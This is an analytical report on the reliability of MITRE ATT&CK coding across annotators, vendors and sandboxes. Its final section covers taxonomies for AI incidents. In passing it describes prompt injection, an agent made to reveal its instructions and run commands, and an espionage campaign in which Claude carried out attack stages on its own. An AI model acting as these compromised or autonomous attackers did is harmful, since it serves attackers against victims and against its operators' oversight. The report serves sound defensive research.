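The other two ways of pairing highlights lead to the same conclusion. One gives 12 passages that both annotators labeled, 9 of them with matching labels, and the other gives 9 passages, 6 of them with matching labels. Matches make up 31% of distinct annotations with the first method and 19% with the second. With all three methods, the annotators chose different techniques for 3 passages, and only one annotator labeled another 17 to 23. In this report, omission caused roughly six to eight times as many disagreements as the choice of label.

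That ratio probably exaggerates the problem. Intrusion reports often describe an act briefly in the introduction and again in detail later. If L labelled one description and S the other, their agreement on the technique would count as two omissions. Some pairs of highlights may also have covered the same behaviour in words too different for the software to match. Comparing the two annotators' lists of techniques for the whole report would remove most of these false omissions, but the paper doesn't give those lists.

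The example is also only one report. Its alpha is close to the average for all 12, but alpha ignores omissions, so we can't tell whether the other 11 reports had as many. The totals don't show this either. L and S each marked an average of 24 sentences per report across the 12, but their totals were also similar in the example, where only about half of the passages were the same.

The two annotators may have missed some of the same passages, which comparing their work can't reveal directly. We can estimate how many with the simplest method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two incomplete counts. S found 11 of the 22 passages that L had marked, or half. If S found half of all the relevant passages, then the 19 that S marked imply a total of 38, which is 8 more than the two found between them.

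This estimate is rough. It assumes that the two annotators missed passages independently, but both were probably more likely to find the obvious ones, which would make the true total higher than estimated. Any matching highlights that the software failed to pair would make it lower. Even so, the estimate suggests that a merged list from two careful readers may still be incomplete.

The annotations of the nine reports that Lange and colleagues tested show further signs of omission. Their labelling scheme had a category for legitimate tools that attackers misuse, but the second annotator marked none. The two annotators also reached an F1 of only 52% on the names of hacking groups, which are written out in the text. Since professionals should be able to recognise these names, the two probably had different ideas about which mentions were worth marking, which would also affect how they labelled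 techniques.

Techniques are easier to overlook than names because reports often don't name them. About two thirds of the technique mentions in the full dataset (2,292 of 3,390) are implicit, meaning the reader has to infer the technique from a description. For example, one sentence describes infected computers receiving commands to download and run the Trickbot malware. The correct label is Ingress Tool Transfer, a term that journalists and most analysts wouldn't use to describe it. A coder who looks mainly for familiar terms will miss many of these implicit mentions.

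Report length probably affects agreement too. The nine reports in the agreement test averaged 46 sentences, less than half the average of about 102 for the labelled dataset. Coders can overlook more in a longer report, so agreement on a typical report could be lower than 54%.

Published answer keys also contain omissions. *TechniqueRAG* (2025), a paper on software that labels threat reports, describes a text in which the attacker used UltraVNC, a program for controlling another computer remotely. ATT&CK has a sub-technique for this (T1021.005), but the reference labels left it out. The paper gives this as a case where the test counts a valid answer as an error. Scoring software or a trainee against an incomplete key penalises them for correctly identifying techniques that the key's writer missed.

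Misclassification can be more common than omission. In FAU's *TTPs Study* (2025), a project on teaching exercises at a German university, computer science students recognised about 80% of the procedures in the digital traces of an attack but misclassified about two thirds when mapping them to techniques. This is not very surprising, since students who know that an exercise contains an attack have good reason to keep looking for it, and beginners know the catalogue less well.

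The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Clearer definitions help coders who are choosing between two similar techniques, but they do much less for coders who overlooked a sentence. Requiring coders to record a decision for every sentence, including the decision that no technique applies, would help more in that case. Ryan and colleagues worked roughly this way. They split the text into sentences before labelling, and 795 of the 2,076 sentences ended up with no technique.

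A coder who stops after the first correct label can miss other techniques in the same sentence. About 40% of the sentences that Ryan and colleagues labelled have more than one technique, and one has nine.

### Common and rare techniques

An average kappa can hide large differences between techniques. Of the 114 techniques that Ryan and colleagues found, 49 still had a kappa below 0.7 after the relabelling. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task. The paper doesn't list scores for individual techniques, so readers can't tell which ones the annotators could apply consistently.

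The first agreement check probably also included few examples of the rare techniques. In the dataset, 27 techniques appear only once and 29 appear between two and five times. The check used 195 sentences, which would have about 190 labels at the dataset's average rate. If half of those labels belonged to the ten most common techniques, about 95 would be left for the other 104, an average of less than one each.

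With so few cases, a single sentence can decide whether kappa is 0 or 1. If a technique appears in one sentence of the sample, kappa is 1 when both annotators mark it and 0 when only one does, even though they still agree on the other 194 sentences. If the technique doesn't appear in the sample, kappa is undefined because there are no cases to compare. A technique that occurs once in the dataset has only about a one in ten chance of being in the first sample.

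Ryan and colleagues don't explain how they obtained a kappa for all 114 techniques from samples of this size. The 57% therefore suggests that agreement was uneven, but it isn't a precise measure of how many ATT&CK techniques people can code reliably. The mean of 0.68 has the same weakness, since rare techniques count as much as common ones.

A larger sample would help measure agreement on common techniques but is an inefficient way to test rare ones. For those, researchers could choose passages that describe rare behaviour, mix in similar passages that don't, and ask both coders to label them. None of the four studies did this. For hundreds of ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques, there is essentially no evidence about whether two people would recognise them in the same text.

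### Small teams and strangers

These studies show that ATT&CK coding is far from arbitrary. Two people who share a version of the catalogue and some rules for using it reach moderate to substantial agreement, at least about which technique fits a passage they have both marked. Preparation may raise agreement further, since the annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.76 before adjudication, labelling sentence by sentence and without sub-techniques.

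But the coders in these studies were mostly close colleagues. L and S are the first initials of the two main authors on the paper by Della Penna and colleagues, whose team met every two weeks while it built the dataset. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, the first two authors were the annotators, and the last author, Md Rayhanur Rahman, supervised them. Rahman is also the last author on the paper by Das and colleagues, so two of the four measurements come from overlapping research groups. Close colleagues can settle many questions in conversation that a written definition leaves open.

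Lange and colleagues came closest to testing agreement with an outside annotator. Their second annotator had no extended training and had not helped write the rules, and the test produced an F1 of 54%. The studies measured agreement differently, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap between this score and the others is due to training. The annotator was still not fully independent, because the researchers selected the reports and supplied the coding scheme.

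Analysts in different companies have much less in common than the annotators in these studies. They may work from different evidence, use different versions of ATT&CK and have different ideas of how complete the list of techniques should be. The researchers were trying to produce complete labels for a dataset, whereas an analyst in the middle of an incident may record only the techniques that affect what to do next. Agreement between organisations is therefore probably lower than the scores in the table, and I expect omission to account for much of the difference. None of the four studies tested this, because none had two organisations independently code the same report.

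## Why do separate organisations label the same attack differently?

Each detection vendor's analysts use their own judgement to choose ATT&CK labels for its detection rules (the stored queries that trigger its alerts), without consulting other vendors. Virkud and colleagues compared three vendors' labels in a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. The labels were for rules rather than incident reports, but the vendors shared no coding scheme beyond ATT&CK itself.

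### Three vendors and 37 threats

The study used Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic's rules from October 2022. The three vendors had 867, 911 and 473 rules with ATT&CK labels, respectively. The researchers ignored sub-techniques because the vendors didn't commonly use them.

To find rules aimed at the same threat, the study searched the rules' descriptions for the names of malware, hacking groups, software flaws and attack campaigns. It started from a list of 3,920 names, added others with a program that picks out keywords, and checked the matches by hand. This produced 191 threats, 37 of which appeared in the rules of at least two vendors and 9 in the rules of all three.

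For 19 of the 37 threats (51%), no two vendors had a technique in common. The vendors agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that all three vendors named, they all agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

The researchers appear to have counted each technique once per threat, so 12.5% is roughly a Jaccard index of 0.125, or an F1 of 22%. In the study by Lange and colleagues, the two annotators had read the same reports and reached an F1 of 54%. Differences between ATT&CK versions probably explain little of the gap, since the three rule sets date from the same month.

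### Why the totals overstate the disagreement

For some threats, the vendors' labels do not overlap at all. Splunk's rules for FIN7, a criminal group, had nine techniques, Elastic's three and Carbon Black's two, and all 14 were different. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge that the range of behaviour behind one name could account for some of the differences. A group like FIN7 does many things during an intrusion, so if one vendor wrote a rule for its phishing documents and another for the way its malware communicates, the labels ought to differ.

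The length of the lists also limits the maximum score. Splunk named a threat in 429 of its rules, Carbon Black in 100 and Elastic in 84. Even if Splunk's list had included all of Elastic's and Carbon Black's techniques for FIN7, at most five of the nine techniques would have been on more than one list.

The researchers argue that their method favoured agreement, because they compared only rules clearly written for the same threat. The rules do address the same threat, but technique labels describe behaviour, which can differ between rules that name the same threat. The totals therefore overstate how much the vendors' analysts differ in judgement, and the study offers no way to calculate by how much.

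Some later papers have ignored this. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 51% as evidence that ATT&CK can't serve as a consistent taxonomy in practice, but the figure can't support a claim that strong.

### Rules that detect the same thing

The stronger evidence comes from a few cases in which Virkud and colleagues looked at what the rules detect.

CVE-2021-4034 is a flaw in pkexec, a Linux program that lets permitted users run commands with an administrator's rights. The flaw gives those rights to anyone with an account on the machine. Carbon Black labelled its rule for the flaw Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548), Splunk chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068), and Elastic used T1068 together with Hijack Execution Flow (T1574). Both T1548 and T1068 fit, because pkexec controls who gets higher rights and the attacker exploits a flaw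 in it. The study doesn't show that a single event would trigger every vendor's rule, but attacks using one flaw vary much less than the behaviour of a whole criminal group.

Meterpreter, a program for controlling a hacked computer remotely, provides a closer comparison. An attacker can gain higher rights on Windows by setting up a named pipe, a channel that programs use to exchange data, and taking on the identity of a more privileged program that connects to it. Each of the three vendors had a rule to detect this trick, and one short command that writes random characters to a pipe would trigger all three rules.

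Carbon Black and Elastic labelled the attack Access Token Manipulation (T1134), while Splunk used Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) and Create or Modify System Process (T1543). T1134 describes the stolen identity, and Splunk's labels describe the means of getting it. None of the labels is clearly wrong, but Splunk and Elastic share only a tactic, Privilege Escalation, and no technique, so their Jaccard index for this event is zero.

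In the last case the vendors disagree about the tactic too. The Windows program nslookup looks up internet addresses, and malware can hide messages in such lookups. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules that fire when someone runs nslookup with certain options, though Splunk's covers one extra option. Elastic labelled its rule Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under Command and Control, while Splunk chose Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. An analyst who relied on the labels would conclude from Elastic's alert that the intruder was sending orders to the machine, and from Splunk's that the intruder was stealing data.

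Inconsistency also occurs inside a single company. Carbon Black had two rules, both associated with the NotPetya malware, for programs started by the Windows process that holds login credentials. One rule matched four known bad programs, and the other matched any program not on a list of harmless ones. Anything that triggered the first also triggered the second, yet only the second was labelled OS Credential Dumping (T1003). Some of the disagreement between vendors may therefore be just ordinary variation between analysts.

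These cases show that people who write rules for the same event can choose entirely different labels. But the researchers picked them as illustrations, so the cases don't tell us how often this happens.

### The same files in three sandboxes

An earlier study, *Survey and Analysis on ATT&CK Mapping Function of Online Sandbox* (Fujii, Yamagishi and Yamauchi, 2022), comes closer to giving a rate. It compared the ATT&CK labels that three online sandboxes, JoeSandbox, Hybrid Analysis and Hatching Triage, gave to identical malware files. These services run a suspicious file on an isolated computer, record what it does, and label the behaviour automatically using rules that each company wrote for itself. Before comparing the labels, the researchers translated outdated identifiers into version 9 of ATT&CK.

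The average Jaccard index was 0.146 for JoeSandbox and Hybrid Analysis, 0.144 for Hybrid Analysis and Hatching Triage, and 0.080 for JoeSandbox and Hatching Triage. For the 1,012 files that all three had analysed, the index across the three was 0.042. The services reported 117 of the 153 techniques in these results at significantly different rates.

Omission explains much of why the lowest pairwise score, 0.080 between JoeSandbox and Hatching Triage, is so low. JoeSandbox listed about 22 techniques per file on average, and Hatching Triage fewer than three. Even if JoeSandbox had reported every technique that Hatching Triage did, their score would have been only about 0.12. The observed score implies that JoeSandbox also listed around two thirds of Hatching Triage's labels.

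Hybrid Analysis listed about 13 techniques per file, so short lists don't explain its index of 0.146 with JoeSandbox. That index implies that only four or five of the techniques matched.

Services are more likely to observe the same behaviour when they analyse the same file than when only the name is the same, but the behaviour can still differ. Hybrid Analysis ran all 1,012 files on Windows 7, while the other two services mostly used Windows 10, and some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox. These two problems probably do not explain the largest differences in labelling. JoeSandbox reported Application Layer Protocol, the label that Elastic gave its nslookup rule, for 815 of the files, and the other two services reported it for none.

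### Students and practitioners

The teaching exercises mentioned earlier, at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), tested people rather than products. Computer science students recognised about 80% of an attacker's procedures but misclassified about two thirds when choosing techniques. Savchenko's *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* gives class sizes of 23 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 8 in 2025.

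Her example is a PowerShell command, Get-PSDrive, with options that make it list the shared network folders connected to a computer. Most students (61.5%) chose Network Share Discovery (T1135), and 38.5% chose System Network Connections Discovery (T1049). These percentages fit a class of 13, so they probably represent eight and five students. Some students evidently gave more than one answer, since the percentages for all the answers add up to well over 100.

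T1135 is the closest match, but T1049 is defensible because a connected network folder is also a network connection. One student apparently chose Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (T1497), which is a plain error because that technique covers malware that checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine. A single misclassification rate counts arguable answers and plain errors together, and a beginner will probably make more of the plain errors.

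The exercises involved only 44 students at one university, and professionals who use ATT&CK every week might do much better. It is also unclear how the instructors decided which answers were right. The two-thirds figure is useful mainly as a sign that recognising an attack and labelling it are different skills.

FAU and researchers from Hochschule München have since begun a survey of practitioners. FAU's *Study survey* builds on earlier interviews with experts and reuses the Get-PSDrive command. Participants choose a technique for the command and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They also say how much detail their work requires and whether a broad group of techniques would be enough. Another version replaces the command with a passage about a hacked website that attacked its visitors through a hidden frame.

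The researchers have also changed how they describe the problem. FAU's *Research Questions* asks how often people misclassify attackers' actions. The newer *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice* tells participants that there are "no strictly correct answers" and treats variation as a normal part of using ATT&CK. The team was still recruiting in May 2026 and has not yet published results.

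### Causes of disagreement

Some techniques have overlapping definitions, as T1548 and T1068 do in the pkexec case. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive hacking groups' behaviour is, gives another example. A rootkit in a computer's firmware seems to fit both the technique Rootkit (T1014), which covers software that hides an intruder's presence, and the sub-technique System Firmware (T1542.001), which covers tampering with the software that starts a computer. Automated labelling is also affected. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) describes a program that labels detection rules with language models, and attributes some of the program's errors to similarities between technique descriptions.

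Experts can label the same attack differently because the report is vague, even when the catalogue defines the techniques clearly. Meng and colleagues illustrate overlap between techniques with a sentence about an attacker who "acquired administrative credentials from the server", which one expert might label OS Credential Dumping (T1003) and another Unsecured Credentials (T1552). But those definitions are fairly distinct, since the first covers extracting credentials from the operating system and the second covers finding them left unprotected. Clearer definitions wouldn't help here, because the sentence doesn't include enough detail to tell which happened.

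An action can also serve several goals. Elastic has a rule for email traffic on port 26, an unusual channel that one malware family has used to communicate with its operators. It lists the rule under both Command and Control and Exfiltration, presumably because the same connection can carry commands in and stolen files out. A vendor that allowed only one tactic per rule would have to choose between them.

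Coders often have to infer the goal from traces that don't reveal it. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines ambiguous techniques as those whose visible signs are not enough to tell an attack from ordinary activity. It advises defenders to look at who acted, when and where, and at what else happened around the same time. Two organisations with different logs can reach different answers even if both follow this advice correctly. Such traces are common. When Fujii and colleagues compared JoeSandbox's labels for malware and for harmless files in the sandbox study, 32 techniques showed no significant difference in frequency.

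Coders also choose different levels of detail. JoeSandbox labelled 938 of the 1,012 shared files Process Injection (T1055), which means running code inside another program, and never used the sub-technique Process Hollowing (T1055.012). Hybrid Analysis used that sub-technique for 333 of the files. Organisations seem to leave most of ATT&CK's finer labels unused. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 85% of the sub-techniques appeared in none of 22 industry sources, although some of those may be rare in attacks.

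Sometimes several labels are valid and the coder records only one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense had this problem when it combined over a million labelled events from different contributors. If an intruder uses PowerShell to run a program from a legitimate user's account, one analyst may record PowerShell and another Valid Accounts (T1078). The Center's remedy is to record both, but the three vendors usually assign only one technique to a rule, as in 84.5% of the rules in the study by Virkud and colleagues.

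Vendors also have a commercial reason to claim as many techniques as possible. The researchers found at least 19 security companies that used ATT&CK in their advertising. The researchers also measured each product's coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which it has at least one rule. Splunk's coverage was 52%, or 25% when counting only the rules that Splunk itself rated as high risk.

This shows that weak rules can inflate a coverage figure, but there is little evidence that anyone chose labels for that purpose. None of the three products covered much more than half of the catalogue, and 53 of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of them. A vendor could have raised its score by adding second and third labels to its rules, but the vendors mostly didn't do this.

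Finally, some labels are mistakes. Sigma is a public collection of detection rules written by hundreds of contributors, and its format accepts any text as a label. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that a Sigma rule for failed attempts to open Windows' database of services has the label Application Window Discovery (T1010), an unrelated behaviour.

### Is the inconsistency harmless?

When Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE, one staff member replied that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be a good thing. MITRE's staff recommend judging a product by the details of what it detects rather than by its list of techniques.

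This is a reasonable defence of labels as explanations. In the Meterpreter case, an analyst learns from T1134 that the intruder is taking over another program's identity, and from T1059 that the intruder is doing so through typed commands. Both labels are correct, and an analyst who saw both alerts would know more than one who saw only one of them. The analyst can also read the command itself. Virkud and colleagues agree that varied labels are unlikely to cause trouble when experienced professionals use them to explain an alert.

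The defence is weaker for nslookup because the two labels imply different goals. An experienced analyst would treat the tactic as a guess and look for other evidence of theft, but a beginner or a manager reading a summary might not.

When companies label the same attack differently, counts of techniques become unreliable. Suppose 100 intruders use PowerShell from stolen accounts. Company A investigates 60 of the cases and records only PowerShell, while company B investigates the other 40 and records only Valid Accounts. A shared database will show 60 cases of one technique and 40 of the other, although both occurred in all 100. If half of B's customers move to A the next year, the PowerShell count will rise by a third to 80 and the Valid Accounts count will fall by half to 20, with no change in what attackers do.

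Disagreement over labels may affect very broad patterns less. Virkud and colleagues ranked techniques by the share of each vendor's rules that covered them, and the vendors' rankings were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. The vendors emphasise many of the same techniques overall even though they rarely agree on the labels for a particular threat.

Inconsistent labels do more harm in coverage scores, because customers use the scores to decide what to buy. If only the pkexec rules were counted, a Carbon Black customer would appear to be protected against T1548 but not T1068, and a Splunk customer against T1068 but not T1548. A consultant might advise either customer to fill the gap by buying the other product, even though both products detect the same attack. A cyber risk company told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

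Consistent labels alone wouldn't make these scores reliable. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) asks whether a rule labelled with a technique can detect it reliably and in every important form. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a related case study of 144 Sigma rules by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, concludes that the labels alone don't show how deep or how good the detection is.

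Comparisons between labels from different organisations are the hardest to correct. An analyst may compare the techniques used in two intrusions to judge whether the same group carried out both. If different companies coded the intrusions, the lists of techniques can differ even when the attackers did the same things, and the analyst may conclude that two groups were involved.

Software trained on labelled reports can learn one team's labelling habits along with the meaning of the techniques. TTPXHunter, a program that assigns techniques to text, scored an F1 of 92% on its developers' own data, but Meng and colleagues report that its accuracy was 22.5% on a dataset that other researchers had built. Inconsistent labelling probably explains only part of the drop, because F1 and accuracy are different measures and the two datasets contain different texts.

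## Which taxonomies could code AI incidents by technique or by failure?

When an attacker uses AI, ATT&CK often has a technique ID for what the attacker did. A phishing email is Phishing (T1566) whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Attacks on AI systems are harder to fit into ATT&CK, and events without an attacker don't fit at all. Other taxonomies cover some of these attacks and events, but people have coded far fewer incidents with most of them.

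### ATT&CK and attackers who use AI

Version 19 of ATT&CK added two techniques that cover attackers' use of AI. One is T1682, the Reconnaissance technique for asking a public chatbot about a target. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) lists two procedures for it. The hacking group APT42 used language models to find official email addresses and research possible business partners, and another group, Kimsuky, used them to identify think tanks and experts to target with phishing emails. The other technique, Generate Content (T1683), belongs to Resource Development, the tactic of preparing materials for an attack.

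Victims can rarely code T1682, because the queries pass between the attacker and an AI company. MITRE notes that much of this activity takes place outside the target's view. An AI company and a victim could therefore both report the same attack accurately but list different techniques.

Version 20 went further and added two attacks on AI systems, direct and indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection means giving a language model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads, such as a web page. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid by Rees, lists Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) under Execution. If a chatbot leaked addresses after reading hidden instructions on a page, the incident would have had no exact label in ATT&CK before October 2026.

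### Anthropic's mapping

Anthropic can see the queries that victims can't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done, extracted the behaviours from the summary, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

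That is an average of 16.7 observations per account. Since the median account used 16 distinct techniques, the researchers probably counted each technique once per account, even if the user repeated it.

The most common technique was Develop Capabilities (T1587), which 574 of the accounts (69%) used, nearly all to write malware. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

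These figures describe what people wanted from a model, which can differ from what they later did to a victim. Suppose a user asks for code that runs inside another program. The user is developing malware (T1587.001), and the malware will perform Process Injection (T1055) if anyone runs it. Guru and colleagues give code of this kind as an example of malware development. Another team might record both techniques or only Process Injection.

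The accounts were also easier to code than average, because the researchers selected them from the accounts Anthropic had banned and chose ones with evidence detailed enough to map. That every observation fit into ATT&CK is therefore not very surprising. The report gives no agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether a second team would have assigned the same labels to the same summaries.

Guru and colleagues think the main limit is ATT&CK itself. Their highest-risk case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the actor behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. GTG-1002 built software around Claude Code that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack on its own, choosing what to do next and which data to collect. The case scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, but its list of 30 techniques looked like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and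 several low-risk accounts had more than 30.

A list of techniques doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent decided on each step. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could change, and Guru and colleagues propose categories that apply across the existing techniques. Such categories seem better than a single new technique for autonomous attacks, because an agent can carry out almost any ATT&CK technique. Coders could then record the technique and the degree of autonomy separately, and those who disagreed about the autonomy could still agree on the technique.

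The mapping was out of date when Anthropic published it on June 3, 2026. Five weeks earlier, MITRE had withdrawn Impair Defenses (T1562), which 55% of the accounts had used, and split Defense Evasion, the largest tactic in the data.

### ATLAS

MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems is called ATLAS. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, but is separate from it, and its identifiers begin with "AML". The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen take their names from ATT&CK, such as Reconnaissance and Exfiltration. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers getting access to a model, whether through a product built on it or by learning its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a model, for instance by poisoning it or by training a stand-in to practise on.

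Converting labels between ATLAS and ATT&CK can introduce errors. ATLAS still has a tactic called Defense Evasion, which it links to ATT&CK's TA0005. Since April 2026, TA0005 has meant Stealth, so a program that followed the link would change every ATLAS Defense Evasion label to Stealth. A coder could also drop the prefix from AML.TA0005, which is Execution in ATLAS, and write the ATT&CK identifier for Stealth by mistake.

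ATLAS is growing much faster than ATT&CK. In September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, or 112 labels. By the May 2026 release, there were about 101 techniques and 170 labels, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. ATLAS therefore grew by about half in eight months, whereas the main part of ATT&CK took more than four years to grow by 22%.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE now releases ATLAS every month. Coders therefore get a label for a new attack sooner than they would with ATT&CK, which has two releases a year, but they are also more likely to be using different versions. Two companies that code the same attack six weeks apart will usually use different versions unless they agree on one.

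ATLAS also includes techniques on weaker evidence than ATT&CK does, some of which have worked only in research. Since September 2025, its data have included a maturity level for each technique. MITRE uses "Feasible" for techniques shown to work in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" for those that have worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" for those that attackers have used in a real incident.

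A technique and its sub-techniques can have different values. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), which covers collecting published models, data and related material, is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. People who code incidents could use this field to limit their labels to Realized techniques, but they would then have no label the first time an attacker used any other technique.

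ATT&CK and ATLAS no longer divide cleanly into attacks using AI and attacks on AI. MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface* describes an ATLAS technique (AML.T0114) in which malware sends stolen data and receives commands through a public AI assistant's website. The attacker uses the assistant as a tool, and the victim may not use AI at all.

Both ATLAS and ATT&CK now have labels for prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it in ATLAS as a single technique (AML.T0051) with direct and indirect forms as sub-techniques. ATT&CK lists the two forms as separate techniques, so coders who disagree about the form agree only on the tactic.

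### Incidents coded with ATLAS

ATLAS includes case studies, each of which describes an event and lists the techniques involved. Some of the events are real incidents and others are exercises. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, marks a 2020 attack on machine translation services as an exercise, and a 2024 case in which criminals used stolen credentials to access cloud-hosted language models as an incident. EC-Council, a company that certifies security staff, counts 57 case studies and calls them real-world cases, but because some are exercises, MITRE has published fewer than 57 real incidents with ATLAS labels. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,800 entries.

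In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the behaviour in the incidents to ATLAS, diagrammed how each attack progressed, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one of these techniques could stop several kinds of attack.

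This use of the labels depends on consistent coding. If coders labelled the same step differently across incidents, it would look less common than it was, and the team might miss a chokepoint. A small team can avoid that fairly easily. The investigation also led to new techniques, so the coders could propose changes to the catalogue when nothing in it fitted, whereas an outside reporter has to choose from the existing labels.

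PromptRiskDB reproduces one of the OpenClaw cases, from when the agent was still called ClawdBot, in which a researcher got the agent to reveal its instructions and run commands, at least once with full control of the isolated environment it was running in. The case also lists things the researcher could have done but didn't, such as sending messages in the users' names. Some coders would count these as techniques in the incident, and others would label only what happened.

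MITRE also collects incidents from other organisations through its AI Incident Sharing initiative (MITRE, 2024), which lets anyone submit a report through a website. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the data with a group of trusted contributors, which organisations that submit incidents are considered for joining. Agreement between strangers on how to code an incident matters most in situations like this, where the reports come from many companies. But the data are protected, so outside researchers can't easily check how consistently anyone codes them.

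The initiative accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks. But ATLAS tactics, like those of ATT&CK, describe an adversary's goals, so ATLAS has no labels for accidents.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the main scheme for technical causes that doesn't require an attacker. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it for the AI Incident Database in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. GMF has separate lists for the AI system's purpose (such as translation or face recognition), its technology (such as a transformer neural network), and the cause of its failure. The failure causes include distributional bias and concept drift, in which the system's predictions get worse because the world has changed since training.

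News reports usually reveal a system's purpose but rarely explain why it failed. GMF therefore has coders label the purpose first, then look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. They use those incidents and their own expertise to infer the likely technology and then the likely cause of the failure. They mark each label "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the report, and add a comment explaining the choice.

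Pittaras and McGregor report on the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The incidents averaged 1.20 purposes, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes each, for a total of about 304 labels. Of these labels, 51% were only potential.

Failure causes were probably less certain than that figure suggests, because it covers all three lists. Pittaras and McGregor write that a system's purpose is nearly always known. If all of the roughly 49 purpose labels were known, 156 of the other 255 labels, or 61%, were only potential. The reports don't contain the evidence to confirm these labels, and lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation because the coders were PhD-level researchers and engineers.

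Marking each cause as known or potential is more useful for counting causes than a label alone. An analyst can count only the known causes, then add the potential ones to see how much the result changes. But the mark also adds a source of disagreement, since two coders who both choose distributional bias may differ on whether it is known or potential.

Looking up earlier incidents could raise agreement between coders without making their labels more accurate. If the first coder to label a translation error guesses the cause wrongly, later coders who consult that incident may repeat the guess. Their labels would agree but would no longer be independent. A fair test of GMF would have to give coders the same earlier labels, or none, and ask them to work separately.

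Coders can add categories to GMF's lists as needed, which lets the scheme cover new technology. But two coders may give the same cause different names, a problem MITRE prevents in ATT&CK by controlling the list of techniques. GMF's early categories were deliberately broad, each with a short name and a description of up to about 30 words.

### Schemes for harm and risk

The AI Incident Database also hosts schemes that describe what an incident did to people. One is the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur later.

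The domain taxonomy, one of two schemes in the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers attacks on AI systems, but none records the attacker's technique. Prompt injection and poisoned training data would both go in the attack subdomain.

MIT's other scheme, the causal taxonomy, is less like GMF than its name suggests. It records whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because its training data were out of date, and a delivery robot hits a pedestrian because its camera was dirty. Both would be coded as unintended outcomes that an AI system caused after release, so an engineer would learn very little from the codes about how to prevent the next case.

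Coders can probably apply the MIT causal taxonomy more consistently than GMF because it has so few options, but their agreement wouldn't show whether they can also agree on technical causes.

None of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database covers all of its incidents. The database hosts several on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues argue that multiple taxonomies can be useful because people can use them to answer different questions. This is true of cause and harm, since one record can include both. But having several taxonomies doesn't resolve a disagreement between two people who use the same one and choose different causes.

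Sidhu and colleagues also point out that any scheme based on technology can become outdated. If its categories predate transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, most current incidents would end up under "other". Adding categories fixes this but makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common weaknesses in software, has a Top 10 for applications built on language models. Its entries range from techniques to failure causes. Prompt Injection, ranked first, is something an attacker does. Excessive Agency, ranked third in the 2026 list, means an AI system has more permissions or independence than it needs, which can cause harm with or without an attacker.

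The list has no levels below its ten entries. OWASP numbers the entries by rank, and an entry's number can change between editions. Excessive Agency was LLM08 in the 2023 list and LLM06 in the 2025 list, so a record has to include the year as well as the number.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which are AI systems that take actions with some independence. Some entries describe attacks, such as Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker redirects an agent's goal. Others, such as Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents, can apply without an attack. Of the schemes here, this list is the most closely tailored to misbehaving agents, but its ten broad entries are less detailed than ATLAS's 170 labels.

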